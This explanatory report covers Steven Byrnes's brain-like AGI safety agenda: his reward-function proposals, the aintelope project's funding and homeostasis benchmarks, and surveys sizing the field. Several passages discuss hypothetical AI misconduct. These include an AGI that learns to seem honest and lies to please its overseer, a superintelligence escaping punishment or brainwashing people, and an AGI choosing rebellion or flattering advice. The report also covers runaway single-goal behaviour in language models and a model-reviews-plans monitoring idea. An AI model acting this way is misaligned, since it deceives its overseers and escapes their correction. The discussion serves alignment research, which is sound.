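Nobody has found this circuit in a brain. Byrnes proposed it to explain everyday experience, so its fit with that experience is only modest evidence for it. Another theorist might find a different circuit that fits equally well. He says many details remain hazy. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of tiny groups of cells with specialised roles, and researchers have not yet measured most of them, so he may reach a question he cannot answer from existing studies. He hopes that projects to map the brain's wiring will produce the missing measurements in bulk within a few years.

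Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, reviewed the programme in a comment on the 2024 annual review. She described its goal as reverse-engineering the human utility function, a formal account of what people want. She did not expect Byrnes to find an explicit version that programmers could put into an AI, but she thought the research could still be very useful. Defining alignment formally requires a theory of agents broad enough to include humans, and neuroscience could help researchers build one. An AI that learns human values might also need a few facts about people in advance, such as roughly how much computing the brain does. She hoped the programme would make more direct contact with mathematics in future.

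On this view, the research could be valuable even if nobody copies the circuit into a machine. But it would then mainly contribute to someone else's theory, whereas Byrnes is looking for a reward function that a programmer can use.

### Putting the instincts into a machine

The 2026 notes start from a scenario in which somebody has already built a ruthless brain-like AGI, and its programmers ask Byrnes what reward function to give it instead. The simplest way to leave out spite and the urge to pick fights would be to make the circuit treat everyone as a friend. This might not work perfectly, because an AGI that never feels an emotion may have trouble recognising it in people.

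Sympathy Reward alone would be dangerous, because an AGI that wanted only to increase human pleasure might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. Byrnes hopes that Approval Reward would prevent this, because in people it leads to pride, respect for other people's wishes and a habit of following social norms.

Programmers would first have to find the AGI's concepts of human emotions and label them. They could let it watch a lot of video, then look inside the trained system for the patterns that correspond to joy or anger. To produce Approval Reward, they would have people talk to the AGI and react to what it did. Byrnes points out that programmers, unlike parents of teenagers, could also choose whom the AGI admired, by using ordinary software that recognises particular people on video.

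Choosing whom the AGI admires does not determine what it will take pride in. If it wants the approval of someone called Hugh, who values honesty, Byrnes thinks it would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because Hugh reacts to how it comes across. It might then lie whenever a lie would please him.

Byrnes prefers to start with something the AGI enjoys for its own sake. A man who loves the taste of wine may come to admire other wine lovers, then take pride in being one himself. Similarly, an AGI that hated being confused and loved understanding things might come to take pride in finding the truth and sharing it. Byrnes thinks he became so scrupulous about honesty this way. He admits that he may like the idea partly because it would make the AGI like him. He is also unsure how the process works in people, and says he would never have thought of such a convoluted plan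 without the human example.

His favourite plan is to build a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI" along these lines and have it advise people on how to protect the world from dangerous AI. He says "I hate it and expect it to fail", but the alternatives seem worse to him. People might ignore correct advice, especially if it called for drastic measures.

### Byrnes's doubts about both routes

Byrnes has no settled solution. At the end of 2025 he wrote that both of his routes to a safe AGI had severe problems that might be impossible to solve, and that each felt like a "hacky mess". He also now saw them as two points on a spectrum, but said this did not help because he disliked the whole spectrum.

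His main worry about controlled AGI was that good desires might not keep their intended meaning as the system continued to learn. He was also uneasy that it had no natural example. By July 2026 he was much more pessimistic about this route than about social instincts.

His biggest worry about social instincts was that they might work well only in an agent that runs at human speed, lives in a human society and has no overwhelming power over others, perhaps for as long as it runs. An AGI could think much faster than people and become far more powerful. If people are decent partly because others can catch and punish them, an AGI with the same instincts might stop being decent once nobody could catch or punish it.

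The 2026 notes present this worry as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. But a superintelligence could make plans in which getting caught was practically inconceivable, so nothing would hold it back. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it.

The optimist replies that Byrnes is willing to annoy people by publicly disagreeing with them when he is confident he is right. He also worries about getting caught in lies that the other person would hardly mind. Both habits suggest that he cares more about being an honest person than about avoiding punishment. People can also care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, whose opinion they cannot manipulate.

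Byrnes concludes that some good motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the agent has the right setup. This is more hopeful than his view in 2025, but the evidence is still mostly introspection, and there are few human examples to learn from. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about thirty years and in Byrnes's view stayed fairly sane and humble. But Lee never had absolute power, and he needed other people in a way that a superintelligence might not.

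The two rewards could also conflict over a long period. An AGI that wanted to maximise pleasure and also respected social norms might slowly change the norms until they allowed what it wanted. Byrnes thinks the AGI could notice this and object. He also thinks some strength of Sympathy Reward would make it care about people without overwhelming its other motives, but he does not know what that strength is.

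Many of these problems stem from the choice of when, if ever, developers should stop adjusting an AGI's desires. Byrnes had repeatedly rejected ideas because continuing was risky, only to find that their replacements carried the risks of stopping and reject those too. He now thinks developers will mostly have to accept the risks of continuing, as human societies already do.

One reader of the notes proposed making AGIs risk-averse instead, citing *Risk-Averse AIs*, by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. Such an AGI would prefer a modest, reliable payment to a gamble on taking over the world, so people could pay it to help with alignment. Byrnes replied that giving honest advice about stopping a rival's dangerous AI might also be a gamble, because people might not follow it. Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and its failure would be a catastrophe for the AGI. If the advice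 has a lower chance of working, the AGI would do better to rebel, however risk-averse it is. It could also take the payment and tell people what they want to hear. The reader disputed his numbers. The disagreement depends largely on how hard it would be to protect the world from a rival's AI, which Byrnes thinks would be very hard.

### Whether the plan depends on a view of ethics

Another reader objected that relying on social instincts meant betting the universe on one view of metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether any are objectively true. The objection appeared in a comment on Byrnes's April 2025 post about David Silver and Richard Sutton's proposals for AI that learns from experience.

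Byrnes said he was confused about how his plan did this. The reader explained that the plan treats an AGI's starting instincts as very important for the values it ends up with. But if objective moral truths exist, the reader argued, those instincts might matter little, and the AGI would need to be able to discover those truths and act on them. The reader thought people should either postpone AGI until philosophers had settled whether such truths exist or find a plan that would work either way.

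Byrnes argued that he and almost everyone else would regret a future without friendship or compassion, and he doubted that further reflection would change his mind. The reader was less sure and thought people might eventually choose "wireheading", or stimulating their own brains to feel constant pleasure. Byrnes also pointed out that humans had invented science and philosophy without a teacher, so a brain-like AGI might be able to work out difficult questions for itself. The reader worried that developers would assume this and never check whether their system could do philosophy well.

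Byrnes has publicly defended moral antirealism, the view that no objective moral truths exist, so it is unsurprising that he gives instincts so much weight. The objection shows that his plan is not neutral, but he described it as possibly "the least-bad plausible plan", and postponing AGI is not an option in the scenario he is planning for. A plan that worked under every theory of ethics would be better, but the reader did not describe one.

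### What depends on one researcher and one patron

Astera's support has allowed Byrnes to spend years on a question without knowing whether he would answer it. He could follow dead ends, drop a line of research when it stopped being productive, and spend a week reading about heritability, which later proved useful. A grant tied to a fixed set of results would have made this harder. He is also free to criticise Astera. In the 2026 notes, he includes it among the organisations whose attempts to build AGI have, in his view, only made the situation worse. He adds that his colleagues on Astera's AGI project do not all share his view of extinction risk.

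This freedom depends on Astera's continued goodwill. The foundation says it will never spend time or money on journal publications and that it openly releases everything it funds. Byrnes had mostly avoided journals anyway. In a comment on the funding site Manifund, he wrote that he sometimes considered submitting his safety ideas to peer-reviewed journals but always decided against it, and that he relied heavily on LessWrong. His work therefore gets much of its criticism from colleagues and from whoever chooses to comment, and nobody is obliged to review it. This can work well. A colleague found a mistake in a draft of the 2025 posts on social drives that made Byrnes rethink and rewrite them completely.

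Because so few people are involved, the programme also depends on what Byrnes is working on. When he turned to alignment in 2025, he put much of his neuroscience aside and published part of his to-do list in case readers wanted to take it up. In the summer of 2026, several of his posts were about language models. One, on how different training methods lead to different kinds of misalignment, had 382 points from LessWrong readers on a listing from that year, compared with 74 for the notes on social drives. The notes are much longer and more technical, so the difference in votes is little evidence of their quality, but it does suggest that even Byrnes's own readers are more interested in language models.

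The colleague who found the mistake was Seth Herd, another safety researcher supported by Astera. Herd works on a different subject from Byrnes, despite having spent 23 years in O'Reilly's laboratory working on models of attention and decision-making. He thinks there is a 50% to 90% chance that the first AI capable of taking control from humanity will be a language model with added human-like abilities, such as lasting memory and better management of its own plans. He calls such systems "loosely brainlike".

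Herd studies how these additions could change a model's alignment. For example, a system that keeps learning after its release might drift from the goals its developers gave it. As a safeguard, he has suggested having a separate copy of the model review an agent's plans before the agent acts. He accepts that Byrnes's kind of AGI could still overtake language models, and some of Herd's work on continuous learning would apply to both. But he is not trying to design a reward function for a brain-like AGI.

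## The aintelope project and its small grants

In June 2022, three members of an effective altruism group in Hamburg began work on one of Byrnes's five-star programmes, reverse-engineering human social instincts. They were Andre Kochanke, a data scientist; Hauke Rehfeld, a Python programmer with a background in games; and Gunnar Zarncke, a software engineer and former chief technology officer. They called the project aintelope and met once a week.

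Byrnes was reading neuroscience to find the brain's actual circuits, while the Hamburg team wanted to give simulated agents candidate instincts and see how the agents behaved. Zarncke announced the project that August in *Brain-like AGI project “aintelope”* (2022). He wrote that it is too easy to build a big theory on this subject and he preferred an approach that would succeed or fail quickly.

### Agents with built-in instincts

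By August the team had a first version of a toy world and an agent meant to learn to live in it, both built on PettingZoo, a Python toolkit for simulations with several learning agents. The agent was a simple reinforcement learner whose instincts would supply the rewards, as the Steering Subsystem does in Byrnes's account of the brain. For example, an instinct for food could penalise the agent for running low, but the agent would have to learn from experience where to find more.

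The team collected more than 60 candidate instincts from neuroscience and other sources. They planned to start with Thought Assessors for food and then add social cues to get the agents to collaborate.

The aintelope team hoped to show that a fairly simple set of instincts could produce complex behaviour in one agent, and that a few instincts could produce prosocial behaviour in a group. They also wanted to know whether agents with instincts needed less training than agents without them. Ideally, the agents would act as if they valued altruism or honesty.

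Even a complete success would have been limited evidence about people. A simulation can show that certain instincts are enough for cooperation in a toy world, but humans might cooperate for other reasons. A list of 60 instincts also gives the experimenter many combinations to try, including more than five million sets of five, and some might produce sharing by luck in a simple world. The comparison of training times was a better test because it had a control group and its result could have gone either way.

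The team presented the project at the Human-aligned AI Summer School in Prague in August 2022 and met three people there who wanted to collaborate. The team kept its code private because of its potential impact, and asked readers whether this was the right decision.

### A grant and a year of volunteer work

Zarncke's announcement mentioned that he was applying to the Long-Term Future Fund, which approved his application in September 2022. *April 2023*, the fund's report on sixteen months of grants (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists $16,600 for a one-year project "to reverse-engineer human social instincts by implementing Steven Byrnes' brain-like AGI". Before funding the project, the fund had helped the team find collaborators by giving $110,000 towards the Prague summer school.

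The team later described its work as entirely voluntary until September 2023, a year after the fund's decision. This is consistent with the grant if the money paid for something other than people's time. In an undated interview, *Humans of AI Safety with Gunnar Zarncke*, Zarncke said that he had started with about ten hours a week after his regular job, and that the fund's money helped to found aintelope as an organisation. The team waited for a tax exemption, completed the company's registration in the second quarter of 2023, and then had to find a new bank because its online bank had closed the account.

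The grant most likely covered the company's costs while its members worked unpaid. Some of the money may also have arrived or been available later, since the acknowledgements in a 2024 research paper list support from the fund through the company. The team has not published accounts that would settle the question.

Volunteers could keep the project going, but they made slow progress. Joel Pyykkö, an AI researcher, joined in October 2022, and Roland Pihlakas, an AI safety researcher, followed in January 2023. In April the team held a one-day hackathon to bring the code closer to Byrnes's framework. At a review the next day, members said they wanted to write software faster and plan it better. Over the following months, they worked on agents with several instincts and on maps of where an agent found rewards. Rasmus Herlo, a neuroscientist, became an adviser that November.

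### How the grant compares with others

Zarncke's grant was about 0.13% of the $13.0 million the fund recommended between January 2022 and April 2023, or 0.14% of the $12.16 million it paid out. It was less than half the average of about $37,000 across the 327 grants the fund paid. The same report includes much larger grants for other theoretical work on alignment.

| Recipient | Work and period | Amount | Decision | Amount per month |
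|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunnar Zarncke | Implementing Byrnes's agenda, one year | $16,600 | September 2022 | $1,400 |
| John Wentworth | Applications of natural abstraction, one year | $180,000 | September 2022 | $15,000 |
| Alexander Turner | Shard theory and the internals of reinforcement learners, one year | $220,000 | April 2023 | $18,300 |
| Vanessa Kosoy | Mathematical theory of learning agents, two years | $100,000 | April 2023 | $4,200 |
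| Jeremy Gillen | Alignment problems in model-based reinforcement learning, six months | $40,000 | October 2022 | $6,700 |
| Anonymous | Computational cognitive neuroscience and AGI safety | $55,000 | March 2022 | Period not given |

Turner studies shard theory, which concerns how an agent's values form as it learns from rewards. Kosoy's grant covered half of her stipend, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, paid the other half.

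Wentworth received almost eleven times as much as Zarncke in the same month, but his grant was a year's stipend for one researcher, while Zarncke's went to a project whose members had other jobs. The fund often aimed to pay a person about 70% of what they would earn in industry, and Zarncke's grant, at $1,400 a month, was too small to meet that target for even one software engineer in Hamburg.

The fund also tended to accept the amount requested if it was close to that guideline, and was more willing to reduce a request than to raise it. Zarncke may therefore have received everything he requested. But if he had asked for three full-time salaries and got $16,600, the grant would suggest strong doubts about the project. Outsiders cannot tell which is closer to the truth without seeing his application.

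The larger grants are limited evidence of the fund's opinion of each agenda. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who evaluated Turner, disagreed "pretty strongly" with the direction of his research. He still thought the fund's grants to Turner were probably among its best in recent years, because Turner had produced more insight than Habryka expected from an approach he considered fruitless. Habryka had engaged relatively little with Kosoy's central work and relied mainly on references and her contributions to other discussions.

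Turner also had a longer record with the fund, which had given him $30,000 in 2020, $30,000 in 2021 and $31,500 in 2022 before it approved the $220,000. A small first grant to a new team is consistent with that pattern. Bergal and colleagues give written evaluations of Turner and Kosoy but not of Zarncke, so it is unclear whether the fund liked Byrnes's agenda, trusted this team, or thought the project was cheap enough to try.

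The list of grants is also a poor guide to how many people wanted to work on the subject. The fund accepted 37.4% of applications, or 50.0% excluding those it rejected without a full review, but it did not list the unsuccessful ones, so readers can't tell whether it turned down several projects on the brain or received hardly any. Another 52 recipients, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund to leave their grants out of the public report.

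Three of the listed grants have descriptions that clearly connect the brain with AGI safety: Zarncke's, the anonymous $55,000 grant, and $4,524 for Samuel Nellessen to study machine learning and possible uses of cognitive science. They total $76,124, about 0.6% of the money the fund recommended. Including Gillen's grant, which concerns the same broad type of learning agent, would raise the share to 0.9%.

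This is a small share, but the fund was willing to support technical alignment work that was not about language models. The grants to Zarncke, Wentworth, Kosoy and Gillen alone make up 2.6% of the total, while Byrnes estimates from later data that the share for the whole field is well under 1%. At least during these sixteen months, an individual with an unusual theory may have had a better chance at this fund than the field's overall spending suggests.

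The timing probably helped too. At the end of 2022, the fund raised its standards because less money was available for long-term projects. It estimated that the new standards would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year, but its managers did not say whether aintelope's was one of them.

### Foresight's support and two other applications

Paid research began in September 2023, when Foresight Institute funded Pyykkö and Pihlakas to work on the project as researchers until February 2024. The institute is a non-profit in the San Francisco Bay Area whose interests include simulations of several AI agents. The team announced the grant without giving the amount.

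As that money was running out, the team had applications pending with the Cooperative AI Foundation and with OpenAI, which was offering grants for research on AI agents. Neither seems to have funded the benchmark work that followed. The November 2025 version of *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas and Pyykkö, 2024) acknowledges Foresight, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Mercatus Center, which had supported Pihlakas's earlier work, but not OpenAI or the Cooperative AI Foundation. The applications may have failed, or any resulting money may have gone to something else.

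Aintelope's subject may have suited the Cooperative AI Foundation. The foundation's list of grants describes outputs that include a cheaper version of scenarios from Melting Pot, a set of tests for groups of learning agents. Aintelope was building similar tests, with more attention to each agent's safety and needs.

### From instincts to benchmarks

Aintelope's emphasis changed around this time. In the interview, Zarncke said the team had started with its own experiments but then decided to focus on tools that other researchers could use to test their agents. Pihlakas credits the Foresight grant with supporting the resulting set of benchmarks, which he and Pyykkö published in September 2024.

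The benchmarks use ideas from biology and economics. Many animal needs are homeostatic, meaning that too little and too much are both bad. An agent that has learned food is good must also learn to stop eating. Other needs cannot replace one another, since a thirsty animal gains nothing from a second meal. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential*, Pihlakas argues that AI systems with such goals would be safer, because a goal with an optimal range gives a system less reason to go to extremes than one it can pursue without limit.

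The tests take place on a grid of seven squares by seven, with a wall around the edge, so the agent moves within a five-by-five area. Pihlakas and Pyykkö built eight main environments and a simpler one to check that an agent could find food at all. They include these situations:

- In the homeostasis test, the agent can sense how much food is in its body and loses points when the level is too low or too high.
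- In the food-and-drink test, it has to keep two such levels within range. Later versions add gold, then silver, which the agent can collect without limit but should not pursue at the expense of its needs.
- In the sustainability test, food grows back more slowly when little is left and stops growing if the agent eats it all.
- In the sharing test, two agents need the same square of food, but only one can eat at a time. An agent earns a cooperation score whenever it lets the other one eat.

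In each test, agents train on one set of random layouts and are evaluated on another, so they cannot succeed by memorising a map. For comparison, the researchers included an agent that moved at random and one that followed handwritten rules. They first ran these two agents for 1,000 episodes of 400 steps each.

The November 2025 version adds agents trained with three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns to estimate how good each action is, while PPO and A2C adjust the agent's behaviour with the help of a critic. The researchers tried several neural-network designs for each algorithm. Scores are averages per step of testing, and higher is better.

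| Test | Random agent | Learning agents, worst to best | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food without limit | 0.85 | 8.10 to 19.75 | 19.90 |
| Avoiding predators | −3.81 | −40.21 to 19.10 | 18.19 |
| Food homeostasis | −90.75 | −92.75 to −72.91 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink homeostasis | −181.76 | −185.50 to −169.57 | 16.12 |
| Sustainability | 9.04 | 0.16 to 5.88 | 0.64 |
| Sharing food | −87.55 | −93.39 to −3.64 | 48.50 |

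The learning agents could do well when more food was always better. Once they had to keep food within a range, most scored about as badly as an agent moving at random, and even the best did only slightly better. The handwritten rules scored above zero, so the task was possible. Keeping the same layout throughout helped PPO and A2C with the easier tests but did not solve the problem, and DQN's homeostasis scores stayed strongly negative.

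The random agent won the sustainability test because it took so long to find food that the food had time to spread across the map. The handwritten agent went straight for the food because its rules did not cover conservation. A high score on this test can therefore come from incompetence, and a researcher would need to watch what an agent did before calling it restrained.

These results show a weakness in specific agents after a set amount of training, and another algorithm or a longer run might learn the same tasks. Average scores can also hide occasional severe failures. In some experiments, Pihlakas saw DQN agents do notably well in 95% of trials and fail badly in the other 5%. He considers even one failure in many runs a reason for caution about long-term use.

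Pyykkö contributed to the early stages of the paper and co-authored its first four versions. By mutual agreement, Pihlakas is the sole author of later versions and thanks Pyykkö in the acknowledgements.

### Similar tests for language models

Pihlakas then explored the same themes in language models. With Sruthi Susan Kuriakose, he tested how models handled biological and economic goals when given a simplified description of their situation. The models sometimes pursued one goal without limit, a failure that Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) call "runaway-optimiser-like" in *BioBlue*. They revised the paper in February 2026.

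People in AI safety had long worried about reinforcement learners that maximise one quantity regardless of the consequences. In *Notable runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta asked whether this concern also applied to language models and concluded, to their surprise, that it did. The failures appeared occasionally, over long runs. *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, a later proposal from the same line of work, describes models that "flip" into pursuing a single goal when they should be balancing several or keeping each within a range. It proposes measuring this behaviour and looking for ways to reduce it.

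This finding is relevant to Byrnes's claim that language models get most of their competence from imitating people. People usually stop eating when they are full, and human writing contains plenty of examples of this, so a model that had learned to imitate such behaviour reliably should have done better. But the models were also trained further after learning to predict text, and the result does not show whether the failure came from the first stage, the later training, or difficulty keeping track of a long task.

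### How much of this tests Byrnes's theory

The benchmarks include needs such as hunger and thirst, which Byrnes would place in the Steering Subsystem. They show that a short list of needs can be hard for a learning agent to satisfy, a useful finding for anyone who plans to write a reward function by hand.

The agents in the published tests do not have the architecture Byrnes describes. DQN, PPO and A2C are general-purpose, model-free algorithms. PPO and A2C have a critic, but none of the three has Thought Assessors. Their failures are therefore weak evidence about whether a brain-like agent would fail, and a success would not have confirmed his theory.

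The sharing test comes closest to the original subject of prosocial behaviour. But its cooperation score depends only on who eats, so it is a "behaviorist" reward in Byrnes's sense. An agent could learn to step aside because this scores points, without representing the other agent as having needs. The test has no equivalent of Byrnes's proposed circuit for compassion.

A commenter on *Building AI safety benchmark environments* raised the related problem that grid worlds in general give the agent ready-made objects, such as food and other agents, and leave out the mass of low-level detail from which people have to learn what is worth valuing. This seriously limits a test of Byrnes's ideas, because it removes the symbol grounding problem that his circuits have to solve. Pihlakas agreed that simulations need enough complexity, and said he had started building benchmarks because existing toy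 problems left out essential goals. But he thought complexity also had disadvantages, since a small grid makes it easier for a researcher to see which goal an agent has failed to meet.

Neither paper reports the experiments the team planned in 2022. They do not compare how quickly agents learn with and without instincts, or show that a few instincts lead a group to cooperate. Aintelope is evidence that Byrnes's call could attract capable people and keep them interested for years, but it has not yet tested whether his programme works.

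### Where the project stands in 2026

Zarncke still runs Aintelope, but its newest research concerns a different question. In *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025), he looks for a way to find agents in raw data without deciding beforehand what counts as one. A power grid, a market or a network of AI programs might contain something that acts like an agent even though nobody designed it as one.

Zarncke's method looks for a boundary around a group of variables. Some boundary variables carry information in, others carry actions out, and the variables inside should have almost no other connection with the outside world. The program groups variables that share a lot of information, tests whether each group has such a boundary, and tries again with fewer groups if the test fails. Real boundaries always leak a little, so Zarncke allows a small amount of leftover shared information between the inside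 and the outside.

So far Zarncke has tried the program on simple simulated agents. It tends to merge agents that share resources, and it treats agents that behave identically as one. It also needs a lot of data, and the computation required rises steeply with the number of variables. Zarncke says it cannot yet find agents in real-world data.

Zarncke hopes eventually to work out whether the agents the program finds will cooperate. His proposed index is κ = bpρ/c, where b is the benefit to one agent from each unit of information about another's action, p is the chance that a cooperative act reaches that agent, ρ is how closely the two are related in what they do or represent, and c is the other agent's cost of revealing each unit. Cooperation should be favourable when κ is above 1. The formula adapts a rule from biology about when animals help their relatives, but he has not yet built it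 into the program.

This work is again about cooperation, but it doesn't use Byrnes's instincts. AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, contributed time and computing power. *Gunnar Zarncke*, a Foresight Institute page on its 2026 grants, lists aintelope's agent-discovery project under "Decentralized and Cooperative AI" but gives no amount.

Pihlakas describes himself as an independent researcher, and the benchmark code has moved from aintelope's account to a separate one. Kochanke, Rehfeld, Pyykkö and Zarncke all contributed to the code. Unlike the team's first simulation, it is public, so anyone who wanted to run the 2022 experiment could start with a working simulated world. They would mainly need to add the instincts and an agent that learns the way Byrnes thinks people do.

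## How surveys of the field sized and judged the agenda

At least four surveys of alignment research include a separate entry on brain-like AGI safety. The first appeared in August 2022, and the others are annual editions of a "shallow review" that began in 2023. The surveys provide the best outside count of how many people work on the agenda and a few short opinions of it.

### The 2022 survey

Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland spent about 75 hours on *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022), a survey that summarised 24 organisations, research groups and individual projects. Larsen wrote roughly 85% of it, mostly during a summer training programme for alignment researchers. The opinion on brain-like AGI safety is his alone.

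Larsen counted about four researchers: Byrnes and three others working on related projects that Byrnes had proposed. The three were probably the founders of aintelope, who worked on it in their spare time. Zarncke gave it about ten hours a week at first. If the other two founders did the same, the four were equivalent to fewer than two full-time researchers.

Larsen thought the work was quite likely to produce useful information and ways of thinking, and that it was "very good that we have some people" doing it. He also thought it was less likely than other research to be dual use, helping people build more powerful AI as well as safer AI. This mattered a great deal to him because he wanted to delay AGI, and for the same reason he wished Anthropic would publish less of its research on how language models work internally. His view that brain-like research is less likely to be dual use is easier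 to defend for studies of the hypothalamus than for studies of how the cortex learns, which Byrnes would prefer people not do.

Larsen approved of the people already working on the agenda but did not call for more people to join them. He was more enthusiastic about some other projects. For example, he wrote that shard theory, which Turner studies, "deserves a lot more work".

Larsen put the chance of brain-like rather than prosaic AGI at about 30%, well below Byrnes's own estimate. None of the later reviews gives odds for the agenda's central assumption, so any outside assessment has to rely heavily on this number. It is weak evidence, since Larsen said he had not read all of Byrnes's series, and he and Lifland warned that many of the survey's opinions could easily change. Larsen also made the estimate before ChatGPT was released.

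### The entry in the annual reviews

The annual reviews try to list every active line of research in technical AI safety, with a few standard facts about each. They estimate staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time researchers count as one.

Gavin Leech (2023), in *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, included any agenda he had heard of that at least one person had recently worked on. He listed Byrnes's as "Social-instinct AGI", with Byrnes as its one researcher and Astera as its funder. He put a question mark under critiques and left that year's outputs blank. The blank may mean only that nobody filled it in, since Leech wrote "Nothing public" for another group he knew had published nothing.

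*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) at first left the agenda out. Byrnes mentioned the omission in a comment and linked to his latest annual review, and the compilers then restored the entry. They listed three outputs: the annual review, his sketch of the neuroscience of social instincts, and his series on how people understand their own minds.

The latest of the three, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, renamed the entry "Brainlike-AGI Safety" and listed twice as many outputs.

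| Survey | People | Outputs listed | Critiques listed | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 4 researchers | No such category | Larsen's own opinion | Not given |
| 2023 | 1 FTE | Blank | "?" | Astera |
| 2024 | 1 FTE | 3 | None found | Astera |
| 2025 | 1 to 5 FTEs | 6 | 1 | Astera |

The second column is not clear evidence of a decline and recovery, because the 2022 figure counts people regardless of their hours and the 2025 range includes the possibility that Byrnes was still the only researcher. The annual reviews name no one else in the entry.

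Other people wrote some of the 2025 outputs. Besides *Reward button alignment* by Byrnes, Arb Research lists *System 2 Alignment* by Seth Herd, *Against RL* by Andreas Stuhlmüller, and a paper by Eli Sennesh and Maxwell Ramstead. If the compilers had these authors in mind, that would explain the wider range. But Herd mainly studies language models with added abilities, so a strict count of work on Byrnes's agenda would probably come to fewer than six.

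The three annual entries summarise the agenda and explain how it might help in almost the same words, so they are not three separate judgements. Leech called it "a sustained and novel agenda" in 2023, and the 2024 compilers kept the phrase, although they said they did not comment on quality. The phrase is not in the 2025 entry.

### How the reviewers counted

The title accurately describes the review as "shallow". The compilers used only public information and were not specialists in most of what they covered. They spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two in 2025. Leech expected the 2023 edition to contain more than ten inaccurate claims and encouraged people to tell him about them.

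The 2025 team searched more systematically. According to *Methodology*, a page on the review's website, they collected about 3,300 links. These included every post on the Alignment Forum, where Byrnes publishes much of his work, and papers by about 120 AI safety researchers. The team also searched for papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract. Language models helped sort the links but missed relevant ones, so people went through much of the collection by hand. The team then asked ten friends to review the draft and fifty researchers to check the parts they knew best.

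A search like this will easily find Byrnes, but it is much less likely to find a neuroscientist who studies the cells behind parenting in mice and has no reason to mention AI safety in a paper. Byrnes depends on such experiments for his work on social instincts. The headcounts therefore measure how many people describe their work as brain-like AGI safety, and are a poor measure of how much relevant science is being done.

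Even the largest headcounts in the reviews are rough. The reviews estimate how many people adjust the behaviour of language models by training them on their outputs, which is most of what AI companies mean by alignment. The estimate was about 1,000 FTEs in 2023, more than 1,000 in 2024 and more than 500 in 2025. But *Methodology* says the whole field was growing by around 20% a year, so its biggest part is unlikely to have halved, and the compilers probably changed what they counted. Estimates this rough can't show whether Byrnes's agenda has one researcher or three.

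### The agenda beside its neighbours

The reviews are more useful for comparisons of scale. Arb Research gives these figures for 2025:

| Agenda | Aim | FTEs | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | Split a language model's internal activity into features that people can interpret | 50 to 100 | 44 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | Have AI produce work that demonstrably meets a formal specification | 10 to 100 | 5 |
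| Scientist AI | Build AI that models the world without pursuing goals in it | 1 to 10 | 2 |
| Human inductive biases | Find what human and machine learning have in common | 4 | 6 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Develop a mathematical theory of agents and their alignment | 3 | 6 |
| Brain-like AGI safety | Work out human social instincts and adapt them for AGI | 1 to 5 | 6 |

Somewhere between ten and a hundred times as many people work on sparse coding as on Byrnes's agenda. Researchers can apply sparse coding to existing models, and a newcomer can start with an open model and modest computing power. The 2024 edition described sparse coding's funders as "everyone, roughly".

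The learning-theoretic agenda, led by Vanessa Kosoy, is a closer comparison. It is also a small, long-running theoretical programme with about the same number of people, but it had several funders. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists EA Funds, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and, indirectly, the British research agency ARIA, with $123,000 in publicly announced funding over two years. The review's entry for Byrnes lists one funder and no amount.

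Research on human inductive biases is similar to Byrnes's work. Its supporters hope to learn how people acquire trust and honesty, and then get AI systems to acquire them too. Arb Research lists Google DeepMind and various academic groups as funders of this research. Someone more interested in the general idea than in Byrnes's version could reasonably add the two headcounts, for a total of five to nine people. Other decisions about what to include are also a matter of choice. For example, a reader of the 2024 edition suggested adding the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese organisation that promotes AGI modelled on the brain.

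At 20% a year, the field would have grown by about 73% from 2022 to 2025. To keep pace, the agenda would have had to grow from four people in 2022 to seven, which is above the top of the 2025 range. On a like-for-like count of FTEs, it would have had to grow only from one to 1.7. The agenda's outputs rose from three to six, but its share of the review's links fell from 1% to 0.75%. The whole review grew from about 300 links to about 800 over the same year, partly because the compilers looked harder.

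### Deeper assessments

None of the surveys attempts the careful check of the neuroscience that Byrnes has asked for. The only critic listed in 2025 is Tsvi BT, who writes about alignment under that name. *Methodology* says that technical critiques are rare across the field and that the review probably misses many of them.

The agenda's size does not fully explain why it has so few listed critics. The 2024 edition lists eight critics for shard theory, which it estimates at one to ten FTEs. Larsen and Lifland reported in 2022 that shard theory's four to six researchers had drawn on Byrnes's account of the brain's reward circuits and on his claim that the brain starts out mostly random. But those researchers were also interested in how reinforcement learning shapes today's models, and a machine-learning researcher can dispute claims about that without reading neuroscience. Byrnes asks critics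 to read fifteen long posts, several of them on neuroscience. Larsen stopped partway, and presumably others did too.

In her comment on Byrnes's 2024 annual review, Kosoy engages with the research more closely than any of the surveys do. But she was mainly interested in its value for a theory of agents, so her comment is little help to a funder deciding whether the circuits Byrnes proposes exist.

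The 2025 edition covers work through November 2025, so it doesn't include Byrnes's revised series or his notes on putting social drives into a machine, which came out in 2026.

### An allocation example

Leech opens the 2023 review by pointing out that improving an allocation of resources requires knowing what it is. The 2022 survey contains both headcounts and odds, which are enough for a rough attempt.

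Two of the survey's 24 entries, both university labs, give no headcount. The others add up to about 238 people, using the midpoint where a range is given. The largest groups are Anthropic with about 35, OpenAI with 30 and DeepMind with 20 to 25. The total counts technical staff, doctoral students and volunteers together, and it includes only three of the roughly twenty people who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The four people working on brain-like AGI safety make up 1.7% of the total.

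If researchers were divided among the kinds of AGI in proportion to each kind's probability, Larsen's estimate of 30% for brain-like AGI would give it 71 of the 238, rather than the four it had.

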